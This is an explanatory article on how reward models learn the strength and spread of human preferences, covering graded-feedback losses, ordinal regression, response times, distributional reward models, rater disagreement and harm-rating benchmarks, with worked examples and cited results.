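Choice rates are easy to measure when people compare the same options repeatedly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. But in reward model data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. If every answer had its own score, fitting those scores would make every gap between compared answers grow without limit.

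Scores learned from simple choices can still reflect degrees of preference because a reward model computes every score from the text with the same weights. In the simplest version, which Du and colleagues use, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. The gap between two answers' scores then depends only on the features in which they differ, so pairs that differ in the same way act like repeated votes on one question.

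Suppose 1,000 pairs of condolences differ only in whether the text offers practical help, and one person labels each pair. If people prefer the text that offers help in 900 pairs, the best-fitting weight for practical help is 2.20. Another 1,000 pairs differ only in whether the text mentions the dead man by name. If people prefer the text that names him in 600 of them, the weight for naming him is 0.41. A text with both features then scores 2.60 higher than a text with neither, so the model predicts that 93% of people will prefer it, even though nobody has compared two such texts. Large reward models learn their own features, but they can pool evidence from similar pairs in the same way.

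The weights capture how reliably a type of difference wins. Even if everyone only slightly prefers correct spelling, the weight for spelling has no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that score gaps in reward models stay finite in practice because developers penalise extreme scores or because the models don't fit the data completely. Developers usually train on the data only once, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The size of the gap for a nearly unanimous preference therefore depends on how long training lasts and how strong the penalty is, as well as on what people chose.

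Pooling also works only for differences that the data contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. A model of kindness trained only on condolences paired with insults would have little basis for scoring an offer of dinner above "Sorry for your loss."

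### How well models predict new choices

Oprea and Bâra tested how well ten language models could learn from simple choices. They used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. The models' accuracy on the test pairs ranged from 60% to 72%.

Oprea and Bâra also report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly drawn chosen answer outscores a randomly drawn rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten models scored from 0.58 to 0.74. Pairwise accuracy suits reward models better, because the standard loss does not train them to make scores comparable across prompts.

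Much better results were possible with the same data. Oprea and Bâra gave the models four extra inputs: the answer's length, a toxicity score, whether the answer was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best model's ROC AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy from 72% to 83%, so disagreement among people can't account for all of its earlier errors. The toxicity score helped most. The models were small (70 million to 7 billion parameters) and mostly old, so larger reward models might extract more from the text alone.

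Like pairwise accuracy, ROC AUC doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would leave both measures unchanged but would raise a predicted choice rate of 75% to 90%.

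## Does asking people how much better an answer is teach the model degree?

Raters can say which answer they prefer and how much better it is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, raters marked the answer they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar dataset from Nvidia. Three to five people judged most pairs, and each had to call one answer slightly better, better, or much better than the other.

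These grades contain information. A reward model that Meta trained only on which answer won matched raters' choices on 79% of the pairs where they called one answer "significantly better", but on 55% of those where they called it "negligibly better". The grades are also noisy. Agreement among Nvidia's raters was 0.49 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped pairs that were still disputed or whose grades averaged zero. Part of that rise comes from the procedure itself, which removes disagreement.

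### Three ways to adjust the loss

The plain Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −ln σ(*d*), where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. Developers have added grades to this formula using margins, weights and soft labels.

A margin *m* makes the winner clear a higher bar when raters found it much better:

*L* = −ln σ(*d* − *m*)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, and a second set a third as large. With a margin of 3, a winner that leads by 2 has the same loss as one that trails by 1 without a margin. The gradient pushing the two scores apart is therefore 0.73, compared with 0.12 for the same lead without a margin.

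Wang and colleagues put the grade outside the logarithm instead:

*L* = −*m* ln σ(*d*)

This scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. It gives priority to strong preferences when the model can't fit every pair, but it doesn't require the better answer to outscore the other by any particular amount.

Soft labels replace the rater's choice with a probability *q*:

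*L* = −*q* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − σ(*d*))

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting *q* to 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss is then lowest at a lead of 2.94 for "significantly better" and 1.10 for "slightly better".

The texts to Ana show how these formulas differ. Suppose raters call a text much better when they put it more than 70 points ahead, and slightly better when they put it up to six points ahead. All five then call the offer of dinner slightly better than the text about the cat. Two call the offer of dinner much better than "He's in a better place now", two call it slightly better and one calls it slightly worse. The table gives the best-fitting gap for each pair on its own, with *m* set to 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "much".

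| | Dinner over cat and bins | Dinner over "He's in a better place now." |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average rating | 3 | 32 |
| Plain choices | no limit | 1.39 |
| Margin | no limit | 3.37 |
| Scaled loss | no limit | 2.08 |
| Soft labels | 1.10 | 0.99 |

The margin and the scaled loss both correctly widen the second gap, but neither limits the first, because nobody preferred the text about the cat. Soft labels limit the first gap but still put the two gaps in the wrong order, because two strong preferences can't make up for one dissenting vote when the highest label is 0.95.

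It is also unclear what a soft label measures. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the number a clear meaning, but raters are then estimating how many people would prefer the answer instead of how much better it is. A rater who followed the instruction should give the offer of dinner a label near 100% against the text about the cat, however small the difference seemed, because nearly everyone would prefer the dinner.

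The adjustments have made little difference to how well models rank answers. Meta's reward model for helpfulness was 62.5% accurate without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which is a concern if the scores are meant to reflect degree. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a margin helped slightly to separate similar answers, but soft labels did not.

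In Nvidia's tests, the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, compared with 91.5 for both the plain loss and the margin. Most reward models still use the plain loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. None of these results shows whether the gaps match the grades.

### Learning where each grade begins

Margins of 1, 2 and 3 assume that the grades are equally far apart, which nobody has checked. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them from the data. If the gap is *s*, the probability of a grade whose interval runs from *a* to *b* is

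P(grade) = σ(*b* − *s*) − σ(*a* − *s*)

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the first answer scores 1 higher than the second.

| Rater's judgment | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer better, by any amount | below −0.5 | 0.18 |
| Equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| First slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
| First better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.20 |
| First much better | above 2.5 | 0.18 |

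The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's grade. If the rater says "slightly better", the loss is 1.41 for a gap of 1 and 3.07 for a gap of 4. The plain loss always falls as the winner's lead grows, even when the rater barely preferred the winner.

With these thresholds, the best-fitting gap between the offer of dinner and the text about the cat is exactly 1, since all five raters said "slightly better". The gap between the offer of dinner and "He's in a better place now" is 1.62. Ordinal regression therefore puts the two gaps in the right order, which none of the older methods did. But the second gap is still much too small relative to the first, partly because the top grade covers every large difference.

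When a model learns the thresholds as well as the scores, training can increase both without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 reduces the loss further. They add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this growth, but the penalty also helps determine the units of the scores.

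### How well the model predicts grades

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method on 448 held-out pairs from Nvidia's data, graded on seven levels from −3 (the second answer is much better) to 3 (the first is much better). The older methods don't predict grades, so the researchers froze each trained model and then fitted thresholds to its scores. The last row of the table is an estimate for a model that always predicts "equal", based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues published.

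| | Mean error in levels | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Soft labels | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Margin | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled loss | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always "equal" | about 1.4 | about 21% | about 55% |

Ordinal regression clearly learned something about preference strength. But the older methods did worse than a constant guess, so beating them is less impressive than it looks. The older methods might have done better if the researchers had fitted the thresholds on pairs the models hadn't trained on. Ordinal regression predicted the exact level for 60% of its training pairs but only half as often for new ones, so much of what it seemed to learn about degree did not generalise.

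Afsharrad and colleagues also report higher accuracy on validation pairs from HelpSteer3, a different Nvidia dataset, with about 55% of predictions at the exact level and about 85% within one level. They give no results for the older methods on these pairs. They also used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, although they chose by ranking accuracy and not by how well each version predicted grades.

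Nvidia's raters could not call two answers equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal grades. A pair in the 448-pair test was graded 0, or "equal", when its raters slightly preferred different answers and their grades averaged about zero. So for roughly a fifth of the test pairs, the level the model has to predict reflects disagreement between raters as well as weak preferences.

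### Are the model's mistakes really milder?

Afsharrad and colleagues say that ordinal regression makes a reward model's mistakes 87% less severe. They trained one model with the plain loss and another with ordinal regression, then looked at the RewardBench pairs that each ranked wrongly. On those pairs, the plain model scored the worse answer 3.83 higher on average and as much as 20 higher. The ordinal model's errors averaged 0.50, and none exceeded 2.5.

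However, the two models' scores are probably on different scales, because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the ordinal model's scores. When the researchers removed the penalty in another run, the scores kept growing throughout training. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would reduce its average error to 0.48 and its largest to 2.5 without changing any rankings. A fairer test would divide each model's errors by the typical size of its gaps, but the paper doesn't report this.

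The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on units, fell from 433 to 282. That comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, on which the method did particularly well. Across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the same version of ordinal regression had the highest average in seven of twelve comparisons, and one of the older methods had the highest in four.

A test with deliberately corrupted grades also suggests that ranking benchmarks are a poor measure of whether a model has learned degree. The researchers randomly shifted every training grade up or down one level, except where the shift would have left the scale. The model trained on these grades averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the one trained on the original grades. They present this as robustness to noise, which is reasonable because the shifts mostly cancel out. But it also means that a model can do well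 on the benchmark without accurate training grades.

### Inferring strength from response time

Asking for grades takes extra effort, and people may not report the strength of their preferences accurately. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer preference strength from other signals, such as how long a rater takes to choose, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference.

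Pooled response times are misleading because some people are slower than others and long answers take longer to read. If one rater takes 2 and 4 seconds to judge two pairs and a slower rater takes 6 and 12, pooling would imply that both of the first rater's preferences were stronger than either of the second's. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater on texts of similar length. It also uses only the order of the times, so it treats 6 seconds versus 12 the same as 6 versus 7.

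Within each group, ResponseRank ranks the pairs from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster pairs larger gaps. For two pairs with gaps *d*₁ and *d*₂, the probability of ranking the first pair above the second is

*e*^*d*₁ / (*e*^*d*₁ + *e*^*d*₂ + 1) × *e*^*d*₂ / (*e*^*d*₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary pair with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Including this pair pushes the model to score each winner above its loser. If the faster pair has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.22. With only one real pair in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

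The method worked well with simulated response times. It needed 61% to 83% as much data as a plain Bradley-Terry model to match its accuracy or strength estimates. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how well a model learns strength by correlating the sizes of the gaps between its scores for two answers with the sizes of the true gaps, ignoring which answer is ahead. They could do this because they had chosen the true values.

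Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times may be a poor measure of how quickly they reached a preference. Training on workers' reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over plain training, which was not statistically significant.

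Agreement among the four workers did help, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. But agreement doesn't measure how strong a preference is, since everyone can slightly prefer the same option, as with the offer of dinner over the text about the cat. MultiPref has no true preference strengths, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned them. Even random rankings beat standard training on MultiPref's own test pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so part of the improvement on MultiPref came from the form of the loss rather than from information about strength.

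### Asking for amounts

A grade gives only an order. "Much better" is more than "slightly better", but nothing says how many slight improvements it is worth. Cardinal feedback asks for amounts that people can add and compare. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are of this kind. If a rater would pay *w* to get the better answer, the loss is

*L* = (*d* − *w*)²

For a single pair, this is lowest when the gap equals the average payment. If the raters of Ana's texts paid one unit for each point of difference in their ratings, the offer of dinner would be 3 above the text about the cat and 32 above "He's in a better place now". These gaps are the differences in average rating that the other methods missed.

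The raters found these questions manageable. Whitfill and Slocum report that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time spent on each pair. In one randomly drawn example of a high payment, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In an example of a low payment, both answers adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

Payments also helped identify which chatbot people preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum had raters judge pairs of answers to three prompts, then choose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on payments favoured the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods' results differed, payments matched the rater's preference 92% of the time and choices 33%.

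In full-scale training, using payments instead of choices changed which pairs the model got right, but barely changed how many. The model trained on payments favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. When each pair was weighted by the payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on differences of style, which is a sensible trade-off if people care less about style.

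Developers can also ask people to rate each answer separately. Nvidia's raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores. Its predictions typically stay within that range and keep the scale's meaning, so a 4 means a perfectly helpful answer to any prompt. By contrast, one of their Bradley-Terry models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. But ratings can be too coarse. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Training on ratings and then on graded comparisons gave better RewardBench results than training on either alone. Apple also combines the two kinds of feedback, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

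The main objection to asking for amounts or ratings is that people use scales differently. One rater might offer $10 for an improvement that another values at $1, because the first is richer or because the payment is hypothetical, as it was in Whitfill and Slocum's study. Averaging the raw amounts would give the first rater ten times the influence. Grades have a similar problem, since one person may call an answer "much better" when another would call it "better". Ordinal regression with shared thresholds assumes that everyone uses the same cutoffs between grades.

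Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, a measure of how widely they vary. Offers of $1, $2 and $3 then become identical to offers of $10, $20 and $30. This is right if the second rater is only richer, but wrong if they care ten times as much about the answers. Dividing can also mislead when raters see different pairs. Someone who judged only trivial improvements would make small offers, and dividing would inflate them to the size of another rater's offers for correcting dangerous medical advice.

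## When people disagree, does the model learn the spread of their judgments?

Suppose ten people compare two condolence messages, A and B. Six find A kinder by 1 unit, and four find B kinder by 5. A wins the vote, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores it 0.41 higher. But on average, people rate B kinder by (4 × 5 − 6 × 1) / 10 = 1.4 units. Most datasets contain only the choices, and a single score cannot show that the raters disagree. Several research groups have therefore built reward models that output a range of scores for each answer.

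### Why pooled choices amount to a vote count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not part of the model's input, such as the rater's identity. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

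They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other answers. In the example of the texts to Ana, "He's in a better place now" has a Borda count of 0.475 and "Sorry for your loss" has 0.35, although both have an average rating of 60. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who are equally likely to see any pair of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

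Borda count can disagree with both the majority and the average, as these made-up ratings show.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters in ten | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Four raters in ten | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average rating | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A has by far the highest average. But B has the highest Borda count because people always prefer it to C. Without C, A would have the highest Borda count.

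Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's ratings with ranks and averaging the ranks, so a strong feeling counts only if it changes the order. This is not always a disadvantage, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win could vote against B in every comparison, even those where they think B is the better answer.

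Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only people's choices can always rank answers by their average value. If six people preferred A by 5 and four preferred B by 1, the votes would be the same as in the opening example, but A would lead by 2.6 on average.

They also find that the Bradley-Terry model gets the order right when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with mild conditions on its shape. Careless mistakes might meet these conditions, but disagreement about "He's in a better place now" does not, because people differ far more about that text than about the one on feeding the cat.

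### Learning a distribution from choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, trains a model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the S-curve of the normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make people's choices as probable as possible. A 60% choice rate could therefore come from a small difference in means between answers people agree about, or a larger difference between answers they disagree about. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

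The bell-curve version would still get the opening example wrong. Φ is above ½ only when A has the higher mean, so a model that reproduces the six-to-four vote must give A the higher mean.

The sizes of the spreads are also arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They prove that knowing each answer's chance of exceeding a low quality threshold and its chance of exceeding a high one would determine its mean and standard deviation. For example, if 84% of people would rate a text above 40 and 50% would rate it above 70, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 30. However, they took their threshold labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the labels may not reflect how much people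 disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between texts rather than from spread around each text's mean. When they used a bell curve for each text's score, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop indicated that the model's input lacked some information, but that information was which instructions the raters had followed, so the test does not show that the method detects differences in values.

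The spread helped rank safe responses above harmful ones. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired a harmful response to each with a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The rate was 13% for a distributional model when responses were ranked by the bottom 1% of their score distributions. Ranked this way, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

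*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly, using ratings from people who had judged the same answers. The study used MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data to test whether a model could identify the pairs on which raters clearly preferred opposite answers. The table gives the ROC AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
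| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's choice | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Original bell-curve method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Bell curves trained on graded preferences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for each rating | not tested | 0.65 |

The second row is surprising because an even split should teach a Bradley-Terry model to give two answers similar scores. The model apparently did not learn to recognise new pairs that would split people. The original bell-curve method did slightly better at this, but it was much worse at predicting which answer people preferred (53% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 66% for the standard model). Zhang and colleagues' own bell-curve version avoided this drop in accuracy. It learned from ties and from whether each preference was slight or clear, and it took into account that a person who likes one answer will probably like a similar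 one.

AI judges were no better at recognising divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues let a judge call ties, but it picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### Distributions with more than one peak

A bell curve describes the ratings for "He's in a better place now" poorly. It would peak at 60, but nobody gave a rating between 20 and 85.

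*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that can represent two camps. The researchers ask a language model to score an answer from 1 to 9, then read off the probability it gives to each digit. The chance that A beats B is the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A scores *s*) × P(B scores below *s*)

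The sum runs over the nine possible scores. Training raises this probability whenever a rater chose A.

A model that can represent two camps will not necessarily learn what scores each camp would give, because different sets of scores can produce the same votes. For example, a six-to-four vote for text A over text B fits perfectly if A always scores 5, while B has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 9. It fits equally well if B always scores 5, while A has a 60% chance of scoring 9 and a 40% chance of scoring 1. People disagree about B in the first case and about A in the second. Comparisons with other texts could help show which text is divisive.

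*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also proves that training pushes the chosen answer's probability towards a score of 9 and the rejected answer's towards a score of 1. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" gave the scores a more definite meaning and cut the model's calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. But this test compared the scores with agreed quality levels, not with the spread of people's ratings. The paper also aims to capture only one kind of disagreement, where raters choose the same winner but differ about how good each answer is.

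Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, compared their model's output with repeated human ratings. Their model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Here, a language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which guides a small network as it turns noise into scores over ten steps. Different starting noise can produce different scores, so the researchers run the process 32 times and treat the results as a distribution. That distribution can have more than one peak.

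In MultiPref, raters were on opposite sides in their overall preferences for 45.64% of examples. The model's distributions were tested on a different dataset. The figure also doesn't mean that opinion was evenly divided, since one dissenter among four raters is enough to put an example in this group. If 86% of people preferred the same answer in every pair and nobody called a tie, four raters would still end up on opposite sides about 45% of the time. Disagreement also depended on the question, with raters unanimous on harmlessness for 87% of examples.

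The test used HelpSteer2, where people had rated each answer from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues measured how far, on average, the model's scores would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ratings. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every answer. The total variation was 0.45 for the model and 0.51 for the baseline, so the model had learned something about individual answers, but not much. For correctness, the model's distance was again shorter (0.85 versus 1.02), but the baseline did slightly better on the two other measures.

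The model's scores also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. This happened for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. The model therefore often produced separate clusters when people largely agreed, and failed to do so in more than a third of cases where they were polarised. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with a bell curve fitted to each answer, so it is unclear how much the extra peaks helped.

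### Recalibrating an existing model

Developers may be able to get much of the benefit without a new kind of model. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five raters had called cyberbullying. The raters also graded severity as mild, moderate or severe. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the comments.

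The researchers trained a classifier on the most common grade for each comment, then compared its probabilities with the shares of raters who chose each grade. They used a version of the Brier score in which 0 is a perfect match. They estimated that even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the split in the whole population would score 0.069, because five raters are only a small sample.

| | Brier score | Share of possible gain |
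|---|---|---|
| Training on majority grades | 0.294 | 0% |
| Adding temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Recalibrating with all the grades instead | 0.144 | 67% |
| Also training on all the grades | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. With two options, dividing by 2 turns a 90% probability into 75%. The researchers chose the number using only the majority grades, so half the possible gain came from correcting overconfidence, without any information about how the raters were split. They then fitted a more flexible adjustment, with 12 parameters, to all the raters' grades.

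Training on all the grades then improved the score by only 0.007. This understates what the extra grades can do, because the recalibration had already used them. Training on all the grades without recalibration gave a score of 0.155, better than temperature scaling did, so the gain attributed to each step depends on their order. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, temperature scaling again provided most of the improvement, though on the abuse data it achieved only 27% of the possible gain.

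These adjustments mostly taught the classifier how much people disagree in general. The 12-parameter adjustment worked as well with one rater's grade per comment as with all five, because it pools information across the whole dataset. The classifier's uncertainty was still little better than chance at identifying contentious comments (ROC AUC 0.54), and recalibration did not improve this.

Raters disagreed about nearly every comment, so making the classifier less confident on all of them was bound to help. Bisharat and colleagues found that models did worst on the few comments all raters agreed on, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split raters three to two.

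Other models have had more success at predicting which texts divide people. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict the variance of people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was at best 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. The actual variances are rough estimates because most texts had only about four or five raters. The hate speech data had about 11 per text, which may partly explain why those predictions were the most accurate.

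Variance does not distinguish a wide range of opinions from two opposing camps, so Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(*P*_low, *P*_high) × (1 − *P*_mid)

The three *P*s are the shares of low, high and middling ratings. With the kindness scale divided into thirds, "He's in a better place now" scores 0.8 on this index and "Sorry for your loss" scores 0. The models predicted high values especially poorly and often underestimated them.

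### Is disagreement noise or a difference in values?

A developer who trains on majority choices treats dissent as noise. This is reasonable if raters dissent only because they misread an answer or click the wrong button, and hiring more raters will then make the majority more reliable. But more raters won't remove a disagreement between religious and non-religious people about what is kind to say to the bereaved.

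Asking the same people again helps separate the two explanations, as it did with borderline items of furniture. If 60% choose A because everyone is unsure, people will repeat their answer only 52% of the time, no more often than two different people agree. If 60% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their answer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing data for cases where one person had rated the same or equivalent items more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which is hard to explain by that person's values. In another dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, including some that were close paraphrases of each other. The same person's ratings of two equivalent prompts were within 15 points of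 each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another version of the same request.

Some of the spread is noise, but it may not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that people who rate most things near 100 have little room to vary. Someone who gave every prompt 100 would look perfectly consistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters could remove thoughtful people with moderate views.

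Zhang and colleagues instead examined what divided people in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical detail or an ambiguous request. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. This is evidence against treating disagreement as carelessness, although they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. Disagreements over length also reflect differences in taste rather than in moral values.

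People may also disagree because they can't decide. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters. Rereading overall was more common among people who agreed, so taking more care doesn't alone explain the disagreement.

People can disagree consistently without having different values, because they may interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater will give the same answer when asked again, so researchers have to ask how the raters understood the instructions to find out whether they disagree about the reply or about the question. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

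When groups of people judge differently, a distribution does not show who holds which view. In the irony data that Bisharat and colleagues used, men and women called a similar share of texts ironic, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the texts. Some of these disagreements would occur by chance because the groups were small. Training on everyone's labels brought the model closer to both groups' judgments than recalibration alone did. But the model matched men's judgments better than women's by almost exactly the same margin as before, because it still gave one distribution per text, regardless of who was reading.

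## How closely do models match human ratings of harm and wrongdoing?

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday behaviour to answer moral questions with short verdicts such as "it's rude". In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that ratings of moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, a general language model, correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Studies of harder cases have found much weaker agreement. Developers have since replaced both Delphi and GPT-3.5.

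Most tests in this period resembled these two. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. Three quarters compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. More than half used artificial dilemmas, and a fifth used cases from real life. Almost all highlighted the morally relevant facts when describing a situation.

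### How clear cases inflate a correlation

Suppose people rate the wrongness of many acts from 0 to 100. Half the acts are harmless, with average ratings around 10, and half are terrible, with average ratings around 90. Within each half, the averages have a standard deviation of 10. A model gives every harmless act 10 and every terrible act 90, so its ratings contain no information about which terrible acts are worse. Its correlation with people is still

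40 / √(40² + 10²) = 0.97

The 40 is each group's distance from the overall average, and the 10 is the variation within the groups that the model misses. Nearly all the variation in people's ratings is between the two groups, so a model that sorts the acts into the right groups gets a nearly perfect score. It would give every act the same rating if it were tested only on the terrible ones.

A model could therefore reach a correlation of 0.95 whether it can distinguish fine degrees of harm and wrongdoing or can barely distinguish degrees at all. Researchers need cases from the middle of the scale to tell which.

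### Harm ratings for borderline requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a test made up mostly of such cases. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from level 0 (completely benign) to level 1 (unambiguously harmful). For a request about illegal gun sales, level 0 is a question about how to buy a gun legally, level 0.5 is a question about whether "private sales" are really untraceable, and level 1 is a request for a guide to smuggling. They then used a search algorithm to pick 150 of the 62,612 versions, with the goal of covering many topics and taking 84% of the requests from levels 0.3 to 0.7 and 2% from the two ends of the scale.

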